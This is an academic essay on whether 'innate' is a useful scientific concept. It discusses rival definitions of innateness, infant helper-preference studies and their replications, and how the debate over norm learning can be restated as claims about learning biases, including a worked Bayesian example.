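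The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* points out that we can sensibly ask what is innate without a settled account of innateness, just as we can ask what people know without a settled account of knowledge. This is reasonable as long as the different definitions of innateness agree about most traits. They agree about grooming in rats but not about fishing in ospreys, and they could easily disagree about norm psychology too.

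Mameli and Bateson therefore treat the question as empirical. They propose counting each trait's i-properties and plotting how many traits have each total. If most traits have either nearly all the properties or hardly any, the curve will have two humps, and "innate" can serve as a rough name for the traits that have nearly all of them. If the curve is flat, they say, the properties don't cluster and scientists should drop the distinction. Nobody has collected the data, and the answer might differ between, say, insect behaviour and human thought.

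The flat curve is the wrong benchmark, however. If half of all traits had each property and the eight properties were independent, the scores would cluster in the middle. About 27 percent of traits would have exactly four properties, and fewer than 1 percent would have all or none. For the nine possible scores to be equally common, the average correlation between two properties would have to be one third. Learning that a trait had one property would then raise the chance that it had another from 50 to about 67 percent on average. The properties could therefore predict one another moderately well even without two humps, so it is more useful to measure how well each one predicts each of the others.

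Even if the properties associated with innateness were strongly correlated, we would need to know what produced the correlation before using it to draw inferences about a new trait. Mameli and Bateson compare innateness to jade. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but differ in chemical composition, so what a chemist discovers about one may not hold for the other. Griffiths, a developmental systems theorist, also argues that "innate" conflates properties that scientists should distinguish.

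The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi accepts the demand for causes but tries to meet it only for human and animal cognition. In *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, Khalidi (2015) lists nine properties, some of which overlap with Mameli and Bateson's, and argues that they tend to cause one another. For example, if very little experience is enough to trigger an ability's development, the ability need not be learned. It can then appear early and develop in many different surroundings, so it is likely to appear in every culture. No single mechanism has to produce all these links. Khalidi notes that Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis are both largely innate, although they arise from quite different kinds of genetic change.

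His best example comes from experiments in which Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reared chicks in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages and then tested whether they could use the shape of an enclosure to find their bearings. The three groups did equally well, so the chicks seem to need little or no experience of corners to develop this ability. In a related experiment, Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke disoriented toddlers by turning them around. The toddlers found their bearings from the shape of the room alone, whereas adults also used other cues.

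Much of Khalidi's other evidence is weaker because it consists of psychologists inferring one property from another. Critics agree that psychologists make these inferences but object that they are unsupported. Khalidi says that nobody has directly tested whether the toddlers' ability would emerge in a range of environments. Researchers inferred that it would, partly because American children grow up in rectangular rooms, where relying on shape alone often leads to mistakes.

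The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks each side is right about some living things. In *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, Shea (2012) discusses a Caribbean hummingbird whose females grow long, curved bills that fit the flowers of one plant, even without contact with anything that could indicate the flower's shape. The bills fit because natural selection favoured genes that led to them, which it could do only if the bills developed fairly reliably in the conditions of the time. A trait with this history therefore tends to be typical of the species and fairly robust, and to fit something the animal never had to learn about. Shea also argues in *Genetic Representation Explains the Cluster of Innateness-Related Properties* (2012) that innateness-related properties occur together more often than chance would predict, especially in non-human organisms, although inferring one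 from another is never logically valid.

Shea thinks that in humans, culture separates even the properties in this rough cluster. When an adult opens a transparent puzzle box and adds plainly useless steps, children tend to copy those steps, while chimpanzees leave them out. Such copying can preserve practices whose benefits no individual could discover, such as a way of preparing food that slightly improves health over many years. Cultural selection can then spread these practices without any genetic change. They can be adaptive, robust and even universal, although every child still has to learn them.

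This argument depends on the claim that cultural selection was important in human evolution, which is part of what supporters of the gadget account are trying to establish. Someone who doubts that culture has shaped human psychology so deeply will also doubt that the properties occur separately so often in humans, but cannot simply assume that they occur together.

Khalidi replies that innateness can be real even if culture sometimes produces the same outward properties, just as jadeite is a real mineral although nephrite resembles it. He admits that these shared properties may make innate abilities harder to distinguish from other abilities. That difficulty may be acceptable for a general theory of cognition, but it is a serious problem for the dispute about norms, where the rival explanations are genetic and cultural inheritance.

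### Helpers and hinderers

The claim that infants like helpful characters shows how much can go wrong. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six to ten months a scene that Heyes describes in her article on whether morality is a gadget. A red circle with googly eyes twice climbed halfway up a slope and went back down. On its third attempt, either a yellow triangle touched it and the two moved to the top together, or a blue square touched it and the two moved to the bottom. The researchers then offered the infants both shapes. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the triangle, the helper.

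Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that infants can see a moving shape as trying to do something, and that they prefer a character that helps over one that hinders. Many psychologists took the result as strong evidence for an innate moral sense, and by 2019 other publications had cited the study more than 1,200 times.

In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top with the helper, while the hinderer's scene involved a collision. Infants might simply have liked the shape they saw with the bounce. When Scarf's team made the circle bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin's group disputed this explanation, but other laboratories were having trouble replicating the original result. Heyes cites a review by Hinten and colleagues, in which only 37 percent of experiments by other researchers had produced a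 preference for helpers.

Hamlin and Wynn published another version in 2011, in which one puppet helped a character open a box and another hindered it. Three-quarters of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues twice failed to replicate this, first copying the method as closely as they could and then changing it slightly. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animated videos of the hill, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Other attempts had succeeded, in Hamlin's own laboratory and in at least one independent one, according to the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana's project page for the much larger study that followed.

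That study was ManyBabies 4, in which Hamlin and other researchers tested a video version of the hill scene. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and analyzed data from 567 of them. In the social condition, 49.34 percent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85 percent of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

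The study excluded 451 infants, which is a lot, though infants often cry, look away or refuse to choose. The result is still strong evidence against the preference in this test, but weaker evidence about infants in general. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that 11-month-olds looked more at the helper in a scene about a ball. It suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. But infants can look longer at something for reasons other than liking it. A larger sample can't remove that doubt, and *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), which looks back on a decade of ManyBabies projects, makes the same point about infant research generally. It now seems unlikely that most infants under ten months reach for helpers after seeing the hill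 scene, but older infants may well prefer helpers in other situations.

Even if every laboratory had found the preference at six months, it could still have been learned. Six-month-olds have had half a year of people feeding them, picking them up and comforting them, and young infants learn quickly. If Scarf and colleagues are right about the bounce, some of the infants learned their preference in a few minutes, during the experiment. Heyes raises a similar doubt about contagious crying in newborns.

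An unlearned preference would not have to be permanent either. Mameli and Bateson point out that babies reliably begin to smile in the fifth or sixth week after birth, and that social life and culture then change their smiling a great deal. Conversely, upbringing easily shapes many tastes in food, but they are hard to change afterwards. A parent who heard that six-month-olds prefer helpers would therefore have no reason to think that the preference would persist without support.

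The failed replications don't show that people learn to prefer helpers, either. A preference could first appear at two or at twelve and still depend little on learning, as may be true of some sexual behaviour. ManyBabies 4 removes one piece of evidence for an inherited moral sense but provides no evidence for the gadget account.

### What people mean by the word

Mameli and Bateson acknowledged that they relied on their own sense of how people use "innate". In 2009, Griffiths, Edouard Machery and Stefan Linquist tested how people use the word by giving them short descriptions of birdsong and asking whether the song was innate. The descriptions independently varied whether a male's song was independent of what he heard when young (fixity), whether all males of the species sang the same song (typicality), and whether the song had a function, such as attracting mates. Fixity and typicality each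 made people more willing to call a song innate. If "innate" meant simply "not learned", typicality should have made no difference.

Function seems to matter less. Nettle's *Innateness is for animals* reports that a 2011 survey of Australian students confirmed the effects of fixity and typicality but not of function. These early surveys were small, and students' opinions about birds may be a poor guide to how scientists use "innate".

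Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put the question to both scientists and laypeople in 2013. Their results are more encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the word. As Khalidi reports, they argue that both groups can filter out the unscientific associations of "innate", especially when they reflect on their answers instead of making snap judgements. People prompted to think carefully give more systematic answers. Scientific training may therefore matter less than the conditions under which someone uses the word, and scientists probably don't reflect much on it when they skim an abstract.

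Nettle ran five studies with 1,008 British adults. In the first, 200 people imagined moving to a new place and noticing that a person or an animal there was good at something, such as finding wild fruit. The odds of calling the ability innate were about five times higher for an animal than for a person, and the odds of saying it was "in the genes" were about eleven times higher. People who more readily described an ability as innate, genetic or biological were also more likely to think it fixed and typical. Nettle accepts that the influence behind this correlation could run in either direction.

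The connections were looser for humans. People who read about an animal and called its ability innate also tended to call it biological, but among people who read about a person, the two answers were almost unrelated. So a psychologist who writes that norm psychology is innate can't count on readers to draw the conclusions they would draw from a similar claim about an animal.

Nettle measured fixity by asking whether the person or animal behaved a certain way because of specific experiences, and counted "no" as a sign of fixity. But answering "no" only denies that the behaviour comes from experience, and a behaviour that is not learned can still be easy to change.

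## Can a better definition rescue the distinction?

Scientists could deal with the ambiguity of "innate" by agreeing to use the word in only one sense. Philosophers have proposed several, often believing that theirs is what scientists have meant all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the recent proposals seldom cite one another, and asks whether they would classify the same traits as innate.

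Two cases show that they would not. One is a three-year-old's readiness to correct Max the puppet when he says he will dax but then builds instead. An adult had just taught her the rule, so the trait in question is only her readiness to enforce it. The other is the belief that water quenches thirst, which the philosopher Stephen Stich used as a test case in 1975. Nearly everybody holds this belief, but people learn it by drinking, so a good definition of innateness should not include it.

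The puppet case has no agreed answer. A definition helps with the dispute over norms only if the child's readiness would count as innate on the instinct account and not on the gadget account. If the readiness counted as innate on both, Heyes and her opponents could agree that it was innate and still disagree about where it came from.

### The same outcome in different surroundings

The simplest repair is the philosopher Elliott Sober's proposal that a trait is innate for a given genotype if and only if it will emerge in every environment within some range. Its norm of reaction is then flat over that range. Sripada and Stich's test for innate rules is a version of this idea. Sober's definition doesn't require genes to work alone, and experimenters can apply it by changing the environment and seeing whether the trait still appears.

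But the belief about water passes this test, since everyone who survives childhood has drunk water. A trait can also fail the test and still seem innate. Khalidi's *Innate Cognitive Capacities* gives the example of exceptional aptitude for chess, which may be largely innate but appears only in people who encounter the game and train for it. Limiting the range to normal environments doesn't help, because the belief about water arises in all of those too, and some of the best evidence for innateness comes from very abnormal environments, as when a deafened bird still develops its species' song.

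Sober leaves the range open and suspects that researchers will have to choose it to suit their purposes. In the puppet case, this choice determines the answer. Both accounts predict that children raised in any ordinary way will protest, because nearly all children grow up among people who correct one another. Their predictions differ for children raised with rules but no correction, which no experimenter could ethically arrange.

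The philosopher André Ariew wanted a definition that applies to the development of one individual. In *Innateness and Canalization* (1996), he objects that a norm of reaction averages over many individuals and shows only what happens when conditions stay constant throughout development. He instead bases his definition on canalization, the biologist C. H. Waddington's term for the buffering of development. On this definition, a trait is innate to the degree that development is bound to produce it despite variation in the environment, both at the start of development and during it. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into a different one.

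This definition makes innateness a matter of degree and connects it with natural selection. Waddington exposed fruit-fly embryos to ether vapour, and some of them developed a second thorax, the middle section of the body. He kept breeding from flies that could respond this way, and after about twenty generations some flies developed one without any ether. Ariew concludes that selection had turned an acquired trait into an innate one.

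Linquist doubts that the landscape explains anything. He argues that most molecular biologists treat canalization as something they still have to explain, and that the picture of a ball in a valley only redescribes it. A more damaging objection comes from birdsong. Ariew had ranked songbirds by how innate their song is, placing first those that sing normally after growing up in silence, then those that need to hear some song or other, then those that need a tutor of their own species.

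Griffiths and Machery answered in 2008 by comparing two birds. A male brown-headed cowbird develops much the same song whether or not he hears other males, while a male song sparrow's song depends heavily on the males he hears. This makes the cowbird's song look more innate. But a male cowbird's song is also shaped by how females respond to his courtship, and most sparrows are much less sensitive to female responses. If an experimenter varies the females instead of the males, the sparrow's song looks more innate. A trait therefore has a separate degree of canalization for each factor in the environment, rather than one overall degree. There are a great many factors, and some are hard to guess, so a trait may seem canalized only because nobody has tried changing the right one.

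The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill suggests always specifying the environmental factor with respect to which a trait is innate. The cowbird's song would be innate with respect to other males' singing, but not with respect to females' responses. This usage is clear and accurate, but it makes the word "innate" mostly redundant, because a biologist who has written that males develop the song without hearing other males adds nothing by calling it innate in that respect.

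Canalization doesn't exclude the belief that water quenches thirst either. Someone who didn't learn this from one drink would learn it from the next, so the belief is bound to develop in almost any conditions. In *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, Mallon and Weinberg object to several definitions on similar grounds and add a requirement. An innate trait must emerge across normal environments and must also come from a closed process, one that can produce only one outcome or very few. Changing the environment of a closed process either makes no difference or stops it. Belief formation is open, since the same mind could have learned that some other liquid quenches thirst, so the belief about water is not innate. The general-purpose learning in Heyes's account is also open. Mallon and Weinberg's definition is an improvement, but someone still has to decide which environments are normal.

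### Causes inside the organism

Requiring a closed process gives the wrong result for human eye colour, which seems highly innate even though the process that produces it has many possible outcomes. Northcott and Piccinini's *Conceived This Way* therefore defines innateness by causes instead, calling a trait innate to the degree that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that external factors do. A human being originates at conception, so the intrinsic factors are the fertilised egg's membrane and everything inside it, including the genes, the chemical marks that regulate them, and the cytoplasm. On this definition, a new mutation is innate even though nobody inherited it, but a gene that an engineer inserts after conception is not.

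To measure how much these factors contribute, Northcott and Piccinini ask what would have happened with different ones. If T is a trait, I the intrinsic factors, E the environment and I* the alternative, the contribution is

T(I, E) − T(I*, E).

Suppose a man is 2 metres tall. He would have been 1.8 metres tall with his friend's intrinsic factors and his own diet, so his own intrinsic factors contributed 0.2 metres. He would have been 1.9 metres tall on a diet with less protein, so his diet contributed 0.1 metres. As in Ann's case, the two contributions need not add up to the whole trait.

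This definition deals well with the cowbird. It counts his singing a cowbird's song rather than another species' song as innate, because the contents of the egg made the difference, and his having one dialect rather than another as acquired. Northcott and Piccinini also discuss a belief much like the earlier one about water, that people can't breathe under water. It is close to universal, but someone who had never come across enough water to worry about, and had never been told, would not have it. They therefore count possible environments as well as actual ones. By the same reasoning, the earlier belief about water is acquired, because someone who got all her fluids through a drip might never form it.

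In the puppet case, the result depends on what the child is compared with. A chimpanzee raised like a human child would presumably not correct Max, so the child's intrinsic factors make a large difference compared with the chimpanzee's. Heyes can accept this as easily as Sripada and Stich, since she thinks genes give humans better learning and memory than other primates have. Northcott and Piccinini admit that their account is thin, but they point out that "fatal" is also a useful word in medicine, although fatal conditions work in very different ways. This is a good defence for a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment will make a difference, but it doesn't help psychologists who already agree that children enforce norms and disagree about the mechanism.

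Lorenz's later theory is closer to what the two sides disagree about. In 1965 he argued that a trait is innate if it is adaptive because of information in the genome. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas revived this view in 2017 and defined information more exactly. In his sense, genes contain information if natural selection favoured them for producing a particular match between trait and environment. Shea's hummingbird is a good example, because its bill fits a flower it has never encountered. The belief about water fails this test because its match with the facts comes from people drinking water. A child's readiness to correct Max would pass if genes had spread because they made children enforce norms, as the instinct account implies, but would fail if Heyes is right.

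Critics object that genes don't literally contain instructions for traits. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that genes code at most for the order of amino acids in a protein, and that everything else is a later effect. The later effects of an instruction aren't part of the instruction. President Nixon's order to cover up the Watergate burglary led to his downfall, for example, but it was not an order to bring that about. Cofnas can reply that his kind of information depends on a history of selection, not on a code. But non-genetic factors can carry this kind of information too, as they can Maynard Smith's.

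Maclaurin (2002), in *The Resurrection of Innateness*, raises a different problem for definitions that rely on selection. People everywhere fall for the same visual illusions. These illusions are probably by-products of how vision works rather than traits favoured by selection, but they seem as innate as the rest of human vision. Maclaurin therefore proposes a broader definition, on which a trait is innate if it becomes built into a population because the resources that produce it persist from generation to generation, whether or not those resources are genetic. Ways of teaching children persist too, and Maclaurin is willing to count language as built in. On this definition, norm psychology could be innate even if it were the kind of gadget that Heyes describes.

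### How the mind came by it

The philosopher Richard Samuels thinks innateness is a matter of where psychological explanation stops. On his definition, a psychological structure is innate if it meets two conditions:

1. Some correct psychological theory includes the structure.
2. No correct psychological theory explains how a person acquires it.

On this definition, a structure is innate if psychology cannot explain how people acquire it, though biology might. The belief that water quenches thirst is not innate, because perception and memory explain how people come to hold it. If Sripada and Stich are right, no such explanation exists for the mechanism that makes a child want to correct Max. The definition is attractive because it shows why nativist claims matter to psychologists. If a structure is innate, they can stop looking for how it was learned.

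Brain injuries are the standard counterexample. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, reportedly acquired new personality traits after an iron rod passed through the front of his brain. No psychological theory explains how he acquired them, but nobody would call them innate. The same difficulty arises with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's imaginary pill that gives people knowledge of Latin.

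Samuels responds by also requiring that the person would acquire the structure in the normal course of events. Khalidi replies that some adolescent depression may result from low levels of chemicals such as serotonin and arguably arises in normal circumstances, yet is not innate. He also objects that innate structures often have psychological explanations. For example, linguists and psychologists study in detail what kind of speech children need to hear, and how much of it, before a supposedly innate capacity for language develops.

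Khalidi's own definition builds on that research. A cognitive capacity is innate for an organism if the organism would show it after receiving input that is impoverished relative to the capacity. Philosophers say such input triggers the capacity. The definition works best when researchers can examine the input closely. In English, someone who says "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one" means another red ball, not just any ball. Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues found that 18-month-olds already understood "one" this way. The researchers also searched recordings of adults talking to children and found that only about 0.2 percent of the relevant uses of "one" could have taught the children this meaning. They concluded that the children had not learned it from the speech around them, though other researchers have challenged this.

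For most abilities, nobody can measure how much information the input and the capacity contain, and Khalidi doesn't try to. He thinks scientists can identify impoverished conditions without numbers, and he accepts that an ability may count as innate relative to one condition but not another. A bird's song, for example, might be innate relative to isolation but not relative to deafness. His account therefore faces the problem that Griffiths and Machery raised for canalization.

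Khalidi rightly holds that when a capacity appears after rich input, we can't tell whether it is innate, because nobody knows whether it would have appeared with less. This applies to the children who met Max, who by the age of three had probably heard many people correct one another. The belief about water is easier to classify, because drinking water when thirsty supplies everything the belief contains.

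### Innate as unlearned

Many psychologists would say that all this is unnecessary, because "innate" just means "not learned". Philosophers usually dismiss this as a platitude, and Mameli and Bateson complained that scientists do not agree on what learning is. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends it. He argues that we don't need a full theory of learning, only some conditions that any kind of learning must meet. He proposes two:

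- The process receives inputs that the environment causes.
- It follows some rule for generalizing from the information in those inputs.

A process that fails either condition is not learning. In many mammals, spontaneous waves of activity in the retina help sort the connections from the left and right eyes into separate layers of a relay station in the brain. This process follows a learning rule in which cells that are active together strengthen their connections. But the activity comes from inside the animal, so the result is unlearned. In tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus*, visual experience drives the activity instead, and Ritchie suggests that the tadpoles may mostly learn to use their two eyes together.

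Gottlieb's ducklings are a harder case for Ritchie. A duckling in the egg hears its own peeping as it would hear any other sound, but it makes the sound itself, so it is unclear whether this counts as an input that the environment causes. Either way, someone who read that the ducklings' preference for the mallard call was "unlearned" might wrongly assume that it needed no experience.

The Latin pill is another obvious problem, since swallowing a pill isn't learning. Ritchie answers by limiting the definition to the debate in which psychologists use it. Following the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, he contrasts what people learn with their "acquisition base", the psychological structures that a mind has before it learns anything and uses to learn everything else. Knowledge of Latin from a pill belongs to neither category, so it is not a counterexample. This works, but the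 definition now relies mostly on the acquisition base, rather than on "unlearned", to determine what is innate.

Margolis and Laurence introduced the acquisition base to explain what nativists and empiricists disagree about. Both sides must accept that people start with some innate base, because humans learn and rocks don't. They disagree about what it contains. Empiricists think it consists mainly of a few domain-general learning systems, while nativists think it also includes many domain-specific ones. These views are two ends of a continuum, and a researcher may lean one way about language and the other way about morality.

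Research on a brain area that responds strongly to faces shows how this changes the question. Researchers largely agree that people need experience to perceive faces as adults do, but disagree about whether the area is specialised for faces or for any similar kind of thing that a person has become expert at seeing. Some studies have found stronger responses there in experts on cars, birds or chess.

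For norms, Sripada and Stich would put their two specialised mechanisms in the base, while Heyes would put in reward learning, memory and an attraction to faces and voices. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke takes a position in between, arguing for six innate systems of "core knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one as representing people as agents who act on objects, and another as representing them as social beings who share experiences and form bonds. A child with these systems would bring considerable social knowledge to the learning of norms without having a mechanism specific to norms. In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) consider Spelke's list too short, because they think poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments support more innate structure.

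"Before" is misleading if it suggests a date, because whether a structure belongs to the base depends on whether the child had to learn it, not on when it appears. A component of the base might mature at twelve. A child might also learn to infer other people's mental states by the age of two and use this ability to learn norms at three. The ability would then help her learn, but it wouldn't belong to the base because she had to learn it.

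### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each definition to the two cases. The middle columns assume in turn that each account of norm psychology is true.

| "Innate" means that a trait | Readiness to correct Max, on the instinct account | Readiness to correct Max, on the gadget account | Belief that water quenches thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| emerges across a range of environments | innate, over ordinary childhoods | innate, over ordinary childhoods | innate |
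| is canalized | highly innate | perhaps highly innate | highly innate |
| emerges across normal environments from a closed process | innate | not innate | not innate |
| results from factors intrinsic at origin | depends on the comparison | depends on the comparison | not innate, if we count lives without drinking |
| is adaptive because of information in the genome | innate | not innate | not innate |
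| has no psychological explanation and arises normally | innate | not innate | not innate |
| appears after impoverished input | innate, though the Max experiment can't show it | not innate | not innate |
| is unlearned and part of the acquisition base | innate | not innate | not innate |

Definitions based only on a stable outcome do worst, because they classify the belief about water as innate and don't distinguish the instinct account from the gadget account when children grow up in ordinary conditions. The definitions that do distinguish the two accounts refer to how a child acquires a trait or to where the trait's information came from. These criteria also differ from each other, because an animal may have to learn a genetic adaptation, as ospreys perhaps do with fishing.

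Even the more successful definitions apply awkwardly to whole traits. A child who tells Max that "it does not go like this" is using a rule she learned a few minutes earlier and words she learned over the past two years. She may also have a motive that nobody taught her. If the instinct account is right, only the mechanism behind that motive is innate, not the protest. *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn*, a paper about birdsong, defends the concept of innateness for studying how behaviour develops but similarly objects to classifying mature behaviours as innate or not.

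Psychologists can still usefully ask whether the child learned each component and, if so, from what input, by what process and using what structures. Khalidi's definition concerns the input, Ritchie's concerns the process, and the idea of an acquisition base concerns the structures. Under all three, the answer could be that she learned the rule, the words and perhaps the habit of speaking up, but not the discomfort of seeing the rule broken.

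### Should psychologists drop the word?

Griffiths, Machery and Linquist think scientists should stop using "innate" as a technical term. They want it to have the same status as "in the blood", which no scientist now tries to define, but they don't want to ban it. Maclaurin quotes Griffiths's advice on what to write instead. If a trait occurs in every culture, or natural selection explains it, scientists should say that. If genes explain why people differ in it, they should call it a genetic difference.

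Besides objecting to its ambiguity, they argue that the word "innate" discourages researchers from looking for subtle environmental influences, and that it draws on a mistaken folk belief that each species has an inner essence which makes its members what they are. If this belief comes naturally, scientists will slip back into it even after they have agreed on a better definition. Machery and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2019 by reanalysing Knobe and Samuels's survey. They found no significant difference between psychologists, linguists and biologists in which birdsongs they called innate. However, only a few scientists took part, and even if they share a concept, they might not misuse a new definition.

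The philosopher Fiona Cowie replied to the eliminativists in 2009. She distinguishes three reasons for giving up a concept: it refers to nothing, it belongs to a failing research programme, or it is hopelessly muddled. She argues that the first can't apply to innateness, because the concept is too unclear for anyone to say what doesn't exist. She rejects the second because the concept has been highly productive, above all in the study of language that Chomsky began. Against the third, she replies that vague and ambiguous concepts sometimes lead to good research, and that philosophers should hesitate to demand clarity from scientists who are making progress. Maclaurin makes a similar point about "species", which biologists define in several ways and don't intend to abandon.

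Productivity is hard to judge, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, psychologists in the United States and England published over 600 articles and books on instincts between 1900 and 1920. Some listed two human instincts and others as many as 110, and hardly anyone cites this work today except as an example of failure. Research on language has been much more productive, but nobody knows whether it would have progressed faster without the word "innate".

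Cowie is right that vagueness alone is a poor reason to drop a concept. But the study of "one" was informative because Lidz and colleagues tested what infants understood and counted how often adults had given them the chance to learn it. They could have reported both results without calling anything innate. Heyes and her opponents can also do without the word when they ask whether children learn to enforce rules, from what experience, and with what mechanisms. If they reported the answer as "norm psychology is innate", many readers would take it to mean that upbringing makes no difference, which neither side believes.

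## How can the dispute be restated as claims about learning biases?

A psychologist who gives up the word "innate" still has to explain why children adopt norms so readily. The two sides can state most of their disagreement as claims about learning biases. A learning bias, which need not be a fault, is anything other than the present data that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others.

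Every learner has learning biases. Suppose a girl is at her grandmother's house when her uncle walks in with his shoes on, and the grandmother tuts. The girl could conclude that nobody may wear shoes indoors, that nobody may wear them in this house, that men must take theirs off, that these shoes are too muddy, or that her grandmother is in a bad mood. What she saw fits all five conclusions, so if she settles on one, something other than what she saw made her favour it. More visits will rule out some conclusions, but there will always be others that fit everything she has seen so far and make different predictions about the next case.

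Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give a barer example. Told that "1,2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3,4 → 5" is valid too, thinking of the number line. Another might guess "3,4 → 3", because it looks more like the original. (This is the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, not the philosopher Paul Griffiths.)

Any sensible account of how children learn norms must include some learning bias. The instinct and gadget accounts differ over which biases children have and where those biases come from.

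### Where a bias can sit

A bias can affect learning at five points, and at each of them it can be general or specific to norms.

| Place | What a bias there affects | A general example | A norm-specific example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | which events the child takes in | looking at faces | noticing anger at rule-breakers more than other anger |
| Reward | which outcomes she seeks | enjoying smiles | enjoying the sight of a rule being kept |
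| Prior expectations | what she thinks likely before seeing any data | expecting people to do what they did last time | expecting that whatever people regularly do is compulsory |
| Hypotheses considered | which conclusions she can reach at all | having the ideas of agent and intention | having the idea of "forbidden" |
| Learning rule | how far an observation changes her | learning more from surprises | learning faster when the lesson is about what one must do |

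Researchers can ask how strong each bias is, how specific it is to norms, and whether it comes from the child's genes, her own experience or other people. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

The location of a bias matters because biases in different places can produce similar behavior. People learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers. Heyes cites later research that suggests this happens because snakes attract more attention, not because of a special learning process, as many psychologists had thought. A learned fear of snakes fades at the same rate as a learned response to something harmless, and instructions change it just as easily, so the learning rule seems to be the same for both.

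She expects the same of norms. The inherited biases on her list are biases in attention and reward, and they help a child learn all kinds of things from other people, not just norms. Sripada and Stich's account also requires biases specific to norms. The mechanism they propose for acquiring norms involves attention, hypotheses and perhaps a special learning rule, while the motive to punish that they propose is a bias in reward.

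The tendency to copy prestigious people shows why a bias's specificity and its source are separate questions. Sripada and Stich suggested that such tendencies are both innate and specific to social learning. Heyes argues that the evidence never supports both at once. Chimpanzees and children under about five do copy high-status individuals, but perhaps only because those individuals are bigger, louder or already being watched by others. Such a bias in attention is inherited and has many other uses. Adults also deliberately choose whom to copy, which is more specific to social learning, but Heyes thinks they learned this from other people.

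### Norm or habit?

Suppose a child has noticed that her family waits until everybody has food before eating. She is weighing two explanations, that this is a binding norm and that it is a mere habit. Now and then somebody starts early. If waiting is a binding norm, such a deviation draws disapproval with probability 0.6. If it is a habit, the probability is 0.2, since people are sometimes irritable anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives

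new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.2) = old odds × 3

for each disapproved deviation. A child who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of a norm needs one such observation to reach 27 to 1. A child who starts at even odds needs three, and a child who starts at 1 to 9 needs five. The table turns the odds into the probability that each child gives to "binding norm".

| Disapproved deviations seen | Start at 9 to 1 | Start at 1 to 1 | Start at 1 to 9 |
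|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 96% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 96% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 99.6% | 96% |

The gap between the most and least norm-minded child shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than 4. Learners with different priors therefore differ most when data are scarce, so a test with a familiar rule, such as sharing toys, will reveal little about the expectations a child started with. Experiments with new objects reveal more. In some that Heyes describes, three-year-olds watch one adult do something once, with no sign that this is how people do it, and still protest when a puppet does something else. Either these children started with a strong expectation that actions follow norms, or, as Heyes thinks, the puppet's action merely surprised them and they weren't weighing hypotheses.

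Even if three-year-olds strongly expect that what an adult shows them is compulsory, they need not have inherited that expectation. A girl who has found that most of what adults show her is compulsory has good reason to expect the same of a new game, so her prior for that game could be inferred from earlier experience.

The probability that a deviation passes without comment is 0.4 if waiting is a norm and 0.8 if it is a habit, so each such deviation halves the odds that waiting is a norm. If it is a norm, ten deviations typically include six that draw disapproval and four that don't, which together multiply the odds by 3⁶/2⁴, or about 46. If it is a habit, typically two draw disapproval and eight don't, which divides the odds by about 28.

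Stronger attention can have the same effect as a stronger prior. Imagine three children in a family where five deviations have drawn disapproval. The child who started at 1 to 9 noticed all five, the one who started at even odds noticed three, and the one who started at 9 to 1 noticed one. All three are now at 27 to 1, and a psychologist who tests them only at this point can't tell them apart. She would have to test them before they had any data, or control what each child saw.

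Attention can also mislead a child, because an angry face is easier to notice than the absence of one. Suppose waiting is only a habit and, of ten deviations, the child notices the two that drew disapproval but misses the eight that nobody minded. Unless she allows for what she missed, her odds in favour of a norm rise ninefold when they should have fallen. A general bias towards angry faces would then make her see norms where there are none, and an observer could easily mistake this for a special readiness to learn norms.

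The remaining biases work differently. A child whose learning rule gives each observation half the usual weight multiplies the odds by √3 instead of 3, so she needs twice as many observations to reach the same odds. A child who can't consider the hypothesis "binding norm" effectively gives it odds of zero, and no amount of disapproval will change that. Reward does not enter the calculation, but two children who are equally sure that waiting is compulsory may differ greatly in how much they care when somebody starts early.

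The calculation describes a learner's biases, whatever process produces them. Toddlers don't multiply odds, and Griffiths and colleagues point out that behaviour can match Bayes' rule even when nothing in the person's head applies it.

### Poverty and wealth

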